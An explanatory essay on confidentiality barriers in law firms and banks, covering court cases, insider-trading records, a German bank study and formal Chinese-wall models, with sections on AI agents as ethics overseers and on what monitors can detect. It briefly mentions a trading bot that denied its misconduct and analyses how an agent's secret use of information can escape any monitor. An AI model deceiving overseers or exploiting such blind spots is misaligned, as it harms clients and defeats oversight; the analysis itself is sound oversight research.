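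The judges let LeBoeuf continue. The earlier work was several years old, and nobody challenged the new team's evidence that they had seen none of it. LeBoeuf also promised the court that it would put the two groups on different floors and monitor the wall. Every April and October, it would check for breaches and write to the bank to confirm there had been none. The bank complained that it had to take the firm's word for the wall's effectiveness, and these promises did little to change that. The trial judge thought the firm had only "just" met its burden, and the Court of Appeal shared his reservations about the firm's decision to take the case at all.

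The burden of proof matters a lot because the person who fears a leak cannot see behind the wall. Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall* reports that a firm does not have this burden when the complaint comes from a former opponent. In the 2020 case it covers, about the design of whisky glasses, the claimant had to prove that the barrier did not work.

### How a conflict check works

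A firm has to know whom its lawyers act for before it can decide whether it needs a confidentiality wall. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for its committee on lawyers' conduct includes a comment that systematic screening for conflicts is "generally required before undertaking a representation". Colorado makes an exception for free legal clinics, where a check is often not feasible. A volunteer there breaks the conflict rules only if they know of a conflict and act anyway.

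Law firms usually check for conflicts using a firm-wide index. For each matter, it lists the client, the other people and companies involved, their roles and a short description of the work. The advice, drafts and emails stay in the matter's own file. When a lawyer wants to take on a new matter, conflicts staff search the index for every name connected with it, including alternative spellings and related companies.

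Suppose Harbor Foods asks a lawyer in a firm's Chicago office to sue Delton Packaging over contaminated cartons. The lawyer sends both names to the conflicts staff with a one-line description. The index lists Delton as a current client of the Boston office, which is negotiating a warehouse lease for it. Rule 1.7 prevents the firm from suing a current client, even over something unrelated, unless both clients give informed consent, and Rule 1.10 extends the Boston lawyers' conflict to Chicago. The staff find the conflict without opening the lease file or learning what was wrong with the cartons.

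Dealing with the conflict can still reveal confidential information. If the firm asks Delton for consent, Delton learns that a lawsuit may be coming, so the firm first needs Harbor's permission to ask. If the firm turns Harbor away, Harbor may guess that Delton is a client. A bank's control room faces a similar problem when it blocks a trade.

The index entries can themselves also be sensitive. When a lawyer changes firms, the new employer needs to know about past clients to whom the lawyer still owes secrecy. According to the official comment on Rule 1.6, the lawyer should ordinarily disclose only the names involved, a brief summary of the general issues and whether the matter has ended. Even this is sometimes too much. The comment's examples are a company planning an unannounced takeover and a person who has asked about divorce before telling their spouse.

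### Wrongdoing that the index misses

Suppose the same firm represents Corran, a property developer, and lets only the team working on a file see it. The property team is preparing contracts for Corran to sell ten plots to Lisle Holdings for $6 million. An email in the property file mentions that Corran's owner secretly controls Lisle and is funding the purchase. The banking team is helping Corran borrow $20 million against its remaining land. The banking file contains a valuation that treats the sale to Lisle as one to an independent buyer.

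Together, the files suggest that Corran is buying its own land to inflate the value of the rest and deceive the lender. The index lists Corran as the client in both matters, Lisle as a buyer and the bank as a lender. No client opposes another, so the search finds no conflict. The staff might expose this scheme by adding a field for who controls and finances each buyer, but the next scheme would depend on some other fact. Each new field would also reveal more client secrets to everyone who can search the index.

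Legal News' *ABA House of Delegates strengthens rule on duty of lawyers* reports that the ABA voted 216 to 102 to amend Rule 1.16, so that lawyers must assess whether a client wants to use their services for crime or fraud. But the duty applies to each representation separately. Corran's property lawyers might see an odd but lawful sale between related parties, and its banking lawyers might see an ordinary loan, so both teams could make an honest assessment and carry on.

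Conflicts staff at a law firm know a line or two about every matter, mostly from before the work began, while a bank's control room staff know a great deal about a limited number of confidential deals. A line or two is enough to answer the standard question of whether the firm already owes a duty to somebody on the other side. Unlike the bank's staff, conflicts staff have no trading record that might later reveal the misuse of a secret.

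### Who may open the files

Someone else has to look further. Many large firms have an ethics counsel or a general counsel, who advises the firm itself, and some have a committee to decide difficult conflicts. *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law* (O'Grady and O'Grady, 2025) cites a 2008 survey in which 62% of the 86 large US firms that responded had a part-time general counsel. Smaller firms are less likely to have anyone in the role.

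Such a person can often read both files in the Corran example. The official comment on Rule 1.6 allows lawyers in a firm to share client information in the course of the firm's practice, unless the client has asked the firm to limit it to particular lawyers. Rule 1.6(b)(4) also lets a lawyer reveal information to get legal advice, including from outside the firm, about complying with the rules. A worried banking lawyer could therefore take the valuation to ethics counsel, who could ask to see the property file.

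The exception for detecting conflicts is narrower. It applies when a lawyer changes jobs or a firm changes its membership or ownership, and only if the disclosure would not compromise legal privilege or otherwise harm the client. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.6* and the North Dakota Courts' version contain the same limits. The exception does not authorise a general search of clients' files for misconduct.

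Ethics counsel work mostly on conflicts, and they depend on lawyers coming to them. O'Grady and O'Grady cite interviews in which some counsel feared that partners would ignore ethical questions or fail to recognise them. Counsel are usually partners themselves, with an interest in the firm winning new business. One study found that firms with a general counsel spent $1 million less on malpractice claims over five years, but that may be because better-run firms are more likely to appoint one.

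Outsiders can see much less because legal privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer about legal advice. The privilege belongs to the client, so the firm cannot waive it to satisfy an inspector. The case summary *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* mentions a New Zealand dispute in which solicitors resisted giving privileged papers to the professional body investigating them for misconduct. In 2003 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, decided in the solicitors' favour. Examiners like those who reviewed barriers at 19 brokers in 2012 would find it much harder to test a law firm's screens against its files.

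Privilege can restrict even who sorts the documents. In *McKenzie v Director of the Serious Fraud Office*, a suspect objected to the British agency's use of its own computer staff to set aside files that might be privileged. Citing *Bolkiah*, he argued that the contents might reach the investigators. The court rejected the challenge in 2016.

### AI agents as ethics counsel

O'Grady and O'Grady propose that firms use specialised AI agents to do much of what ethics counsel do now. A human adviser cannot follow every lawyer's work, but an agent could review each step, read calendars and attend client meetings, so lawyers would not need to recognise a problem or ask for help. In one of their examples, an agent reviewing an asylum application notices a possible conflict with a client who joined the firm after the case began, which later conflict checks had missed. In another, an agent hears a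 chief executive admit to an accidental dumping of toxic waste and reminds the lawyer of the rule that permits disclosure to prevent serious harm.

O'Grady and O'Grady also expect an agent to be less self-interested than a partner, since it earns no fees and has no career to protect. The trading bot that denied its misconduct in the 2023 British demonstration is a reason to be cautious about this. They accept that an agent could learn bias from its data or instructions, and that decisions requiring discretion should go to a human. They also call the technology's competence an open question, though models have improved a great deal since, and knowing the rules is now probably the smaller difficulty.

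An agent that reviewed all the firm's work would know more about every matter than the conflicts staff or a control room. It could catch Corran's fraud, but it would also see the information behind every screen in the firm while advising lawyers on both sides. Even the warning in the asylum case could tell a lawyer something about another client. The firm could send such warnings only to a human ethics counsel, or give each matter a separate agent that can't see the others. But separate agents would miss Corran's fraud for the same reason the two teams did.

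A former client could also ask a court to stop the firm from acting, and the firm would then have to prove under *Bolkiah* that there was no real risk of the agent passing on what it had read. The judges in the LeBoeuf case relied heavily on the lawyers' sworn evidence, their professional integrity and their knowledge that breaking a promise to the court would be contempt. The firm could not rely on any of these for an agent, so it would need technical evidence of what the agent could read and whom it could tell.

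## Do the barriers hold? Court cases and trading records

Court cases and trading records give some evidence of whether secrets stay behind a barrier. A large German study found that banks traded suspiciously well in the shares of companies they lent to.

### The open database at Virtu

Virtu Americas, a US broker, ran two businesses with conflicting interests. It executed orders for large institutional investors, usually for a commission, and it traded shares for its own profit. When the SEC (2023) charged the firm and its parent company, it explained that a Virtu trader who saw a big customer trading a share all day could guess that the customer would do the same over the next few days, and trade first.

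Virtu told its customers that it kept the two businesses apart. National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations but Walks Away* (2025) quotes phrases the SEC objected to, including "information barriers" and "systematic separation between business groups". Virtu used them in presentations, a customer letter, a press release and answers to customer questionnaires, according to Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023). The SEC alleged that Virtu told some customers that only employees who needed the data could see it, which would have excluded its own traders.

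From January 2018 to April 2019, the SEC alleged, practically anyone at Virtu Americas and its affiliates could open the database of completed customer orders with either of two widely known, shared usernames and passwords. The database showed who each customer was, what they had bought or sold, how much and at what price. The SEC also alleged that Virtu had no policy that dealt directly with this database and gave employees no training on it, according to Global Relay's *SEC sues Virtu Financial for misleading customers about data safeguards*. Virtu found the weakness in August 2018 but did not fix it until April 2019, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025).

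The shared logins also made it hard to tell who had looked up a customer's trades. AI agents that share accounts can cause the same problem. Investment Executive reported that the SEC alleged Virtu did not track who used the data, and that it is now impossible to determine whether the firm's traders profited from it.

Virtu called the case meritless and said its controls had been reasonable. It correctly noted that the SEC had not alleged any misuse of the data, but that is weak evidence that the barrier held, because by the SEC's account Virtu lacked the records that would have revealed misuse. According to KELO-FM, Virtu also said that it had itself reported the problem to the SEC in 2019, and that the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business onto the database.

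No court ruled on the facts of the dispute. In August 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the SEC's claims. At the hearing, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier case settled how to apply section 15(g), the duty to police barriers that Congress imposed in 1988. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) describes the settlement that ended the case on December 2, 2025. Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent order not to violate section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including those that Virtu had misled customers.

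### Lawyers who opened other teams' files

In May 2026 US prosecutors charged 30 people with insider trading based on secrets from several large law firms. The alleged scheme lasted a decade, covered nearly 30 mergers and acquisitions and made tens of millions of dollars, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (*Thirty Individuals Charged in Global Insider Trading Scheme Netting Tens of Millions*). One trader, a chief executive based in Dubai, has pleaded guilty, according to Law360's *CEO Cops To Conspiracy In BigLaw Insider Trading Case*. The charges against the others are still allegations.

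The SEC's *Complaint* (2026), filed the same day against 21 people, gives the most detail about how the information leaked. It centres on a corporate lawyer who worked at several of the firms. In about 2018 he allegedly told a friend that he searched his firm's document system by keyword and opened the results in preview or read-only mode to leave less of a trail. Between 2020 and 2023, at two firms, he allegedly opened files on four takeovers that he was not working on. The firms had given each deal a code name, but the names gave little protection once he could open the draft merger agreement.

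One of these deals was Amazon's planned purchase of iRobot, which makes household robots. Prosecutors say the lawyer viewed confidential papers about it on June 7, 2022, while he was on leave from the firm. The SEC says that on June 9 a man in Florida spoke by phone with a friend of the lawyer and bought iRobot options less than 20 minutes later. The man had not bought any iRobot securities for about four years. When the companies announced the deal that August, iRobot's shares rose 19%.

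Nobody could notice this sequence as it happened, because the law firm had the access records, the buyers' brokers had the trades, and neither had the phone records. The sequence became clear only when investigators combined the records, as with the two agents' logs in the bank example.

The firm could have run a simpler check without any trading data. A program could compare the names of people opening a deal's files with the list of people working on the deal, and report anyone not on the list, without reading the documents. A lawyer on leave who repeatedly opened another team's merger papers would be an obvious case to investigate. The SEC listed dates and documents, so some record of the access probably survived despite his precautions.

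The SEC does not say in its complaint whether the firms ran such a check, or why nobody acted if they did. Evidence on this may still emerge, because the lawyer has asked three former employers, Sidley Austin, Latham & Watkins and Goodwin Procter, for records to help his defence (Law360, *Ex-BigLaw Atty Wants Firm Docs For Insider Trading Defense*). Goodwin has hired another firm to oppose his request (Law360, *Goodwin Taps Simpson Thacher For Inside Trading Docs Fight*).

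The SEC alleges that the friend the first lawyer confided in, also a merger lawyer, passed on secrets about deals he was properly working on, including the sale of Enstar, an insurance group. In July 2024 the first lawyer allegedly read Enstar documents on the friend's computer, in the friend's apartment. A check on who opens files would not have caught the friend, because the log would have shown an authorised lawyer opening his own files.

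Support staff can also see a lot, as SEC examiners noted in 2012. *Former Cravath employee considers plea deal after insider trading charges* (Robert, 2026) reports that in November 2026 authorities arrested a former employee of the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore on insider trading charges. Law360's *Ex-Cravath Staffer In Plea Talks After Insider Trading Charge* identifies the defendant as a document processing specialist.

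### The failures that reach court

These cases show how barriers fail, but not how often, because neither a working barrier nor an unnoticed leak results in a court case. According to Virtu, the SEC learned about the database because the firm mentioned it during a routine examination. A firm that kept quiet, or never noticed the problem, might not have faced a case. Investigators uncovered the alleged law-firm scheme only after it had run for years.

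Cases also tend to involve large sums or large price changes. In Germany, almost all the insider trading prosecutions that the financial regulator, BaFin, described in its annual reports for 2012 to 2017 concerned news that moved a share price by more than 10%. Someone who used inside information to make 4% per trade would hardly appear in the public record. To find such trading, researchers have to start with all trades rather than court cases.

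### What German banks bought before the news

Germany is a good place to test whether barriers hold, because a German bank with an effective barrier may lend to a company and also trade its shares for the bank's own profit. The bank's lending staff often know a great deal about the company, since German law requires banks to obtain financial information before they make a loan, and loan contracts commonly oblige companies to report important changes in their business.

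*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023; working paper, current version July 2026) tested whether this knowledge reached the traders. It combined two confidential datasets for 2012 to 2017: BaFin's record of every securities trade by banks with a German licence, and a register of those banks' larger loans held by the central bank, the Bundesbank. Nobody had previously linked the two for supervision.

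The study covers 47 banks and 618 listed German companies outside the financial sector. It includes about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, and 39,994 corporate events such as earnings reports, changes of forecast and takeovers. A bank counted as having a lending relationship with a company if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least 25% of its loans. Twenty-eight of the banks had at least one such relationship. Five large banks accounted for 83% of the relationships, but the results did not depend on any single bank.

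For each bank and event, Haselmann and colleagues took the number of shares the bank bought in the preceding two weeks, subtracted the number it sold, and divided the result by all the company's shares. They then estimated this equation:

*net purchases = β₁ × relationship + β₂ × relationship × good news + event effect + bank-industry effect + error*

"Relationship" is 1 if the bank is a main lender to the company and 0 otherwise. "Good news" is 1 if the share price rose relative to the market around the event and 0 if it fell. So β₁ measures how main lenders traded before bad news compared with other banks, and β₂ measures how much that difference changed when the news was good. The event effect removes anything about the news that was the same for every bank. The bank-industry effect removes each bank's usual pattern of trading in an industry's shares.

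The most informative events were unscheduled: early announcements of results, separate management forecasts, and unexpected dividend changes. Haselmann and colleagues concentrated on material events, in which the share price moved by more than 2% relative to the market. For these, β₁ was −0.10 and β₂ was 0.31, in hundredths of a percent of the company's shares. This means that main lenders sold more than other banks before bad news and bought more before good news. The main lenders reversed their purchases within about a month.

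The amounts were small. Before good news, the extra purchases averaged about 0.0021% of the company, or roughly €47,000 of shares in a company of average size. But this average includes the many events before which a bank did not trade at all. Before unscheduled events that moved the price by less than 2%, lenders' trading did not differ clearly from that of other banks.

The researchers also looked at how often the banks traded in the right direction. They called a trade suspicious if the bank bought before good news and sold afterwards, or sold before bad news and bought afterwards. Trading at random would produce this pattern 25% of the time. Around material unscheduled events, the rate was 25.8% for banks without a lending relationship and 6.2 percentage points higher, about 32%, for banks with one. Counting only the trades before the news, lenders traded in the right direction about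 59% of the time and other banks about half the time.

A compliance officer could not detect a difference of 6.2 percentage points by watching one company's shares. The officer would need about 400 such trades to have an 80% chance of telling a 32% rate from a 26% rate, by a standard sample-size calculation, but the average company in the study had about six unscheduled events in six years. An overseer would need to combine data from many companies or have other evidence, such as a log showing that the trader had opened a loan file.

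The banks' profits also suggest that the advantage mattered. For 33 banks with suitable data for 2014 to 2017, Haselmann and colleagues valued each bank's positions every day and added up the gains and losses for each quarter. A bank made roughly €400,000 more per quarter trading the shares of a company it had a lending relationship with than trading another company's shares. Banks had an average of 11 such relationships at a time, so the extra profit would be about €4.4 million a quarter for each bank. The banks lost money on average on shares of companies they had no lending relationship with.

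When the researchers compared a bank's profits on one company's shares during the relationship with its profits on the same shares at other times, the estimated difference doubled to about €800,000, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. The profit figures also cover all trading in the shares, including positions the bank held for months, so some of the difference may not come from confidential information.

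### Ruling out expertise

A bank that lends to car makers may understand the industry well, and its traders could profit from that understanding even if no confidential information leaked. The comparison within industries addresses part of this objection. Haselmann and colleagues also tested the objection in several other ways.

The banks' advantage was much larger around unscheduled events and appeared when the news surprised the market. Expertise should help most with scheduled events, which analysts can prepare for. The advantage was also visible before takeovers, especially when the borrower was the target or was selling a business. Companies often discuss such deals with their main bank in advance, for instance to arrange funding.

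The researchers also found no significant advantage before a lending relationship began or after it ended. If the advantage came from expertise, it should have continued after the company repaid its debt. For the same bank and company, unusual purchases before good news occurred only while the bank was a main lender. These purchases were about three times as large in the quarter after a substantial new loan, when the bank had probably just received fresh information.

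One test covered banks' trades in companies they did not lend to. Suppose a bank's borrower plans to buy a company that has no relationship with the bank. If the bank's traders are good at judging that company, they should do well before all its news, but if they are using the borrower's secrets, they should do well only before news that involves the borrower. The researchers found the second pattern. The chance of a suspicious trade rose by about 20 percentage points before events involving both companies, while the same banks had no advantage before the second company's other news. The test used only 742 observations, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

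Together, these tests make expertise an unlikely explanation. Traders might pay closer attention to a company only while their bank is lending to it, which would fit the timing but would not easily explain why the banks did well in a second company's shares only when its news involved their borrower.

The study has no direct evidence of a leak, because the data contain trades and loans but no messages. It cannot identify which trades used secrets or who passed them on. It also measures only what got past the barriers and has no comparison group of similar banks without them, so the barriers may have stopped most leaks or very few. The results are still strong evidence that the barriers at these banks did not stop every leak.

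### Risk managers as a possible leak

A loan officer could tell a trader confidential information in conversation. Haselmann and colleagues also consider whether information could pass through a bank's risk managers without anyone deliberately breaking a rule. Risk managers have to know about both the bank's loans and its trading positions, because a company's collapse could cause losses on both. German regulations require this central view to protect financial stability. Risk managers therefore sit above the wall, and they set limits on how much risk the traders may take.

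Changing these limits can reveal confidential information. Suppose the trading desk has bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and the lending side learns that the company is about to announce excellent results. A risk manager who knows both facts can foresee a loss and may reduce the desk's limit for those shares. The traders then have to buy shares to close their bet, and they may guess the reason for the cut even though the manager has said nothing about the results. In this case, the information leaks through ordinary oversight. A later section calculates how much an overseer's actions can reveal.

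The researchers had no data on limits, so they tested this idea indirectly. They worked out whether each bank held the borrower's shares, had bet against them or had no position 15 days before a material unscheduled event. Then they compared how lenders and other banks traded from that starting point.

| Bank's position 15 days before the news | Lenders' extra net purchases before good news | Lenders' extra net purchases before bad news |
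|---|---|---|
| Bet on a fall | 0.81 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Held shares | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| No position | 0.04 (weak evidence) | −0.03 (not significant) |

*Hundredths of a percent of the company's shares; from Haselmann and colleagues.*

The effect was largest among lenders that had bet on a fall in share prices. They bought heavily before good news, which reduced or closed the bets that were about to lose money. Lenders that held shares sold before bad news. One would expect this pattern if risk managers had tightened limits on dangerous positions.

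A direct leak could produce the same pattern. A trader who hears that good news is coming will probably want to close a bet that the news would turn into a loss. Lenders that already held shares also bought more before good news, which a tighter limit can't explain. Someone might have raised those limits, or given the traders more information than a change in limits would reveal. Haselmann and colleagues accept that direct leaks could explain the results and present risk management as a plausible but unproven channel.

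The banks' trading patterns are some evidence that the suspicious trading was deliberate. Lenders tended to build suspicious positions through many small trades, which attract less attention than a few large ones. A bank also changed how it traded a company's shares when its lending relationship with that company began or ended. Lenders did not buy or sell unusually before news that moved the price by more than 10%, the kind regulators were most likely to investigate.

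These habits fit deliberate use of secrets better than accidental leaks, because a risk manager's limits would not obviously lead traders to hide what they were doing. Some of the habits also have innocent explanations. Haselmann and colleagues note that splitting a large order into small ones is also a normal way to avoid moving the price. A trader can rarely be sure beforehand whether news will move a share by 8% or 12%.

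Other traders seem to have suspected that the lenders had inside information. Buyers and sellers know each other's identity in private trades but not on an exchange. When lenders traded a borrower's shares privately, they got a worse price than on an exchange by about one cent per share, which was more than a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. A dealer who thinks the other side has inside information will ask for a better price as protection. Before major good news, lenders made more of their purchases on exchanges, where sellers could not tell who they were.

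If limits do carry information, replacing the traders with AI agents would not remove the problem. A trading agent has to know its limits to obey them, and it could learn to trade on sudden cuts just as the agent in the bank example could learn to trade on valuation requests. A bank could make its limits less informative by changing them on a fixed schedule or for groups of companies at once, but its risk managers would then react more slowly or less precisely to danger.

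### Why other studies disagree

Researchers had looked for this kind of trading before, with mixed results. Haselmann and colleagues summarise several studies that found it:

- Massa and Rehman (2008) and Bodnaruk and colleagues (2009) reported that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from banks in the same group.
- Jegadeesh and Tang (2010) found profitable trading before takeovers by advisers to the target company.
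- Ivashina and Sun (2011) found that institutional investors who took part in a loan did unusually well in the borrower's shares around major changes to its terms.
- Massoud and colleagues (2011) found that hedge funds bet against companies before the start or renegotiation of loans in which the funds took part.

Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) used US data to examine trades by clients of investment banks that advised companies on deals, as well as the banks' own market making (standing ready to buy and sell so that customers can trade). According to Haselmann and colleagues, Griffin and colleagues found little evidence that people connected to the adviser traded on its secrets before takeovers or earnings announcements. They also argued that more detailed data cast doubt on earlier findings, many of which relied on reports of investors' quarter-end holdings.

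This criticism is partly valid. If a fund does not own a share at the end of December but does at the end of March, quarterly reports cannot show whether it bought the share in January or the day before a takeover in March. But the German study, which also used individual trades, did find an effect, so better data cannot be the whole explanation.

Much of the disagreement may come from whose trades the researchers examined. When Haselmann and colleagues repeated their main test on the kinds of trades that Griffin and colleagues had studied, they found no significant effect in German banks' trades for clients or in trades that the banks had labelled as market making. The effect came from trades the banks made for their own profit. The two studies therefore largely agree where they overlap, and the US result is not evidence that the barriers hold for a bank's own trading desk.

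The source of the secrets also differed. An adviser learns about one deal, while a main lender may receive information about a company for years. Griffin and colleagues concentrated on takeovers and on earnings announcements, which are usually scheduled. The German effect was strongest around unscheduled news, though it also appeared before takeovers.

Germany and the US also differ. German companies traditionally have close ties to a main bank, which may give that bank more secrets to leak. The US has historically enforced its insider trading laws more aggressively. The Volcker Rule, adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, also bans US banks with insured deposits from most trading for their own profit, though it exempts market making. The German figures are therefore a poor estimate of what happens at American banks today. They are more relevant to banks that are still allowed to lend to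 a company and trade its shares for their own profit, with only a barrier between the two activities.

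## What an overseer with a partial view can detect in principle

An overseer of the German banks would have needed about 400 trades to notice the lenders' advantage, because each trade contained so little evidence of it. Computer scientists have worked out general limits of this kind using models far simpler than a bank. With these models, they can prove that no person or program, however clever, could detect some breaches from a given set of records.

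### The Brewer-Nash rules

Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) turned the barriers of British financial firms into rules that a computer could enforce. They noted that correct enforcement could give an English firm a legal defence. Their model has subjects (people or programs acting for them) and files, each about a single company. All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies belong to the same conflict class. Two oil companies' datasets therefore share a class, while a bank's belongs to another.

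The system keeps a table of every file that each subject has opened. The table starts empty, so a new subject may open any file. After that, the read rule lets a subject open a file only if it belongs to a dataset the subject has already opened or to a conflict class in which the subject has opened nothing. For example, an analyst who begins with Oil Company A can also read about Bank A but never about Oil Company B. If the analyst had begun with Oil Company B, the ban would apply to Oil Company A instead.

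A subject can therefore reach at most one dataset in each class. If an analyst who has opened Oil Company A's file asks for Oil Company B's, the system refuses. The table already contains the first access, and the rule allows a new file only if it is in Oil Company A's dataset or in a different class. Each analyst can read about only one competitor in a class, so covering all the files in a class of five takes at least five analysts. Employing five people is expensive, but a bank can start a fifth AI agent for very little.

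Secrets can also cross the barrier when someone copies them into files that others can read. Suppose one analyst reads about Oil Company A and Bank A, while a colleague reads about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's secrets into Bank A's files, the colleague can read them. The write rule prevents this by letting a subject write to a dataset only if the read rule allows access to it and the subject can't read sensitive files in any other dataset. Sanitised information, disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from, doesn't count as sensitive, and everyone may read it. Brewer and Nash proved that under these rules sensitive information never leaves its own company's dataset.

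The write rule would have stopped the leak in the two-agent bank example. The advisory agent had read the deal file, so the rule would have barred it from writing anything to the shared research library, including its request for a valuation. The rule works only if the engineers realise that sending a request counts as writing.

### Where an overseer would fit

A compliance officer who investigates both oil companies breaks the read rule when they open the second company's file. The order of requests doesn't matter, because the theorem covers every subject. The two-agent bank has the same problem if its deal files and trading records count as conflicting datasets, since a monitor could then read only one of the two logs. The model therefore needs an exception for oversight.

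The exception also has to cover writing. An officer who had read both datasets could not write to either, or save a report, because the report would belong to another dataset.

*Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) presents a version of the model with an obvious place for such an officer, at the top. Each file has a label listing the companies whose information it contains. Information may flow only upwards, from one label to another that lists all the same companies and more. The top label is for mixtures of competitors' secrets. Sandhu assigns it to nobody, because such mixtures violate the policy, and remarks that files at that level might as well not exist.

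In a bank, the control room is at that top level. An overseer with the top label could read everything, keep notes and alert colleagues who have the same label. But it could not block a trade or question a trader, because either would send information down to the trading desk. A bank that wants its overseer to intervene has to make a further exception and decide how much information may flow down.

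Some exceptions are narrower. *Lattices for Security Policies* (Foley, 1990), a report for a British defence laboratory, mentions "trusted subjects" that may break the flow rules in a controlled way. In one of its examples, a hospital administrator may read patients' accounts or write to their medical records, but can no longer write to the records after reading the accounts. In another, a system manager and an operator can open a password file only together. A bank could likewise require two people to be present before anyone opens both agents' logs. This would deter idle curiosity, but two people would learn about the deal instead of one.

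### Corrections to the model

Conflict classes work only if, whenever A conflicts with B and B with C, A also conflicts with C. The computer scientist Tsau Young Lin objected in the year the model appeared that real conflicts don't work like this. Foley repeats Lin's Cold War example, in which the Soviet Union conflicts with both the United States and the United Kingdom, which don't conflict with each other. A law firm could face the same situation if a client is suing two friendly companies. Listing conflicting pairs instead of using classes solves the problem. Fehis, Nouali and Kechadi (2016), in *A New Distributed Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, complained that engineers were still building cloud systems on the original classes.

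Sandhu objects mainly to the write rule. Under it, a consultant who has read two clients' files can never write anything again, even if the clients are a bank and an oil company with no conflict between them. Sandhu would apply different rules to people and programs. The consultant may work for both clients, but in separate sessions, and a program started in one session can use only that client's files. The consultant still remembers both clients' secrets. Sandhu accepts this because a dishonest consultant could always leak them by telephone, so the firm has to trust its consultants anyway.

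This solution fits an AI agent that starts each session with no memory of the others. If the agent carries notes from one client to the next, it is more like the consultant than the program, and the firm has less reason to trust it.

Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992) relaxed the write rule differently, by letting conflicts change as information moves. Fehis and colleagues developed a similar model in which each file has a list of the companies whose information may have reached it. If an analyst who has read about one company writes to a neutral file, anyone who later reads that file loses access to that company's competitors.

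In the two-agent bank, this would attach the secret deal to the research library as soon as the advisory agent wrote to the library. The trading agent could then read the library or trade the target's shares, but not both. Teams working for a competitor of the first client could not use the library either. If many deal teams used the library, it would soon be closed to most of the bank.

In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024) produced computer-checked proofs of all four theorems in the 1989 paper. They had to supply a definition of information flow, which the original lacked. They also noted that, as a side effect of the write rule, a subject that opens a second sensitive dataset loses the right to write to the first. An agent that looked up another client halfway through a job might therefore be unable to save its work.

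The theorems are therefore sound, but their assumptions are weak. The table contains only what a subject opened on that system, so it omits what an analyst learned in a previous job. Sandhu suggests recording such knowledge when the person joins. A language model trained on one client's documents would need a similar entry, which someone could add only if they knew about the training. Brewer and Nash also assume that sanitising works, but a summary without the client's name may still identify the client if it describes the only company of its kind. Information can also leak through side effects, such as how busy a shared system is. In a later tutorial, Sandhu noted that access rules of this type do not cover these "covert channels".

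### Why one record may not show a breach

An auditor with one complete log can test compliance with the Brewer-Nash read rule by checking whether each access was allowed. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls this kind of rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run of a system.

The bank ultimately cares whether the secret affected the trading. Noninterference, from work by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer at the research institute SRI, formalizes this idea. SRI describes one part of a system as noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other part later observes. Clarkson and Schneider's version requires that for every possible run of the system, there is another possible run in which the secret side did nothing and the other side observed the same events.

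To know whether the deal influenced the trading agent's purchase of 50,000 shares, an overseer has to know whether the agent would have bought them without the deal. That run never took place, so even an overseer who reads both the trading log and the advisory log won't find it. Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperty" for rules about a whole set of possible runs, which nobody can check by looking at only one run.

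An overseer can sometimes create the missing run with a software agent, though never with a human trader. The bank could restart the trading agent from a saved copy of Monday's data, delete the valuation request and see whether the agent still buys. The result may be hard to interpret because an agent may act differently each time for reasons unrelated to the secret.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) calculates how many reruns an overseer needs to detect a secret's effect on purchases. If the secret changes the chance of a purchase by ε, the number of reruns needed grows in proportion to 1/ε². Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of reruns, and detecting a change of five percentage points would probably take hundreds.

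The overseer must also choose what to compare. Suppose the agent's output has 20 fields, a leak is equally likely to appear in any one of them, and each field changes in 10% of reruns even without a leak. If the overseer compares one pair of runs and raises an alarm at any difference, comparing more fields catches more leaks but causes more false alarms. By Xu's formula, comparing nine or ten fields is best, but its accuracy is only 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

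Noninterference is also stricter than most firms want. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* points out that complete separation of the two sides is unrealistic and that not every interaction between them is a breach. A bank's restricted list, risk limits and wall-crossings all let the private side influence the trading side on purpose. An overseer who found that a deal had affected trading would still have to determine whether that influence was permitted.

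On the other hand, definitions based on what is possible can be too lenient. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It passes the test because its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Yet the design also allows an implementation that always outputs the secret bit. Similarly, a trading agent that might buy with or without a deal could still buy far more often when there is one, and an overseer needs probabilities to capture that difference.

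### A limit on every monitor

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the records a monitor sees when the agents behave honestly, and P₁ the distribution when they misuse a secret. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of records A:

*TV = the largest possible value of P₀(A) − P₁(A)*

TV is 0 if honest agents and dishonest agents produce every record equally often. It is 1 if no record could come from both.

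Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of honest cases that the monitor approves and the share of misuse cases that it flags. A monitor that approves everything scores 50%, and so does one that tosses a coin. Xu applies a classical result from statistics, which says that for any monitor at all:

*balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV*

The proof is short. Let A be the set of records that the monitor approves. It approves an honest case with probability P₀(A) and flags a misuse case with probability 1 − P₁(A). Its balanced accuracy is therefore

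*½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]*

and by definition the last bracket cannot exceed TV. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly those records that are more likely to come from honest agents. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a monitor that sometimes tosses a coin only averages the scores of monitors that don't.

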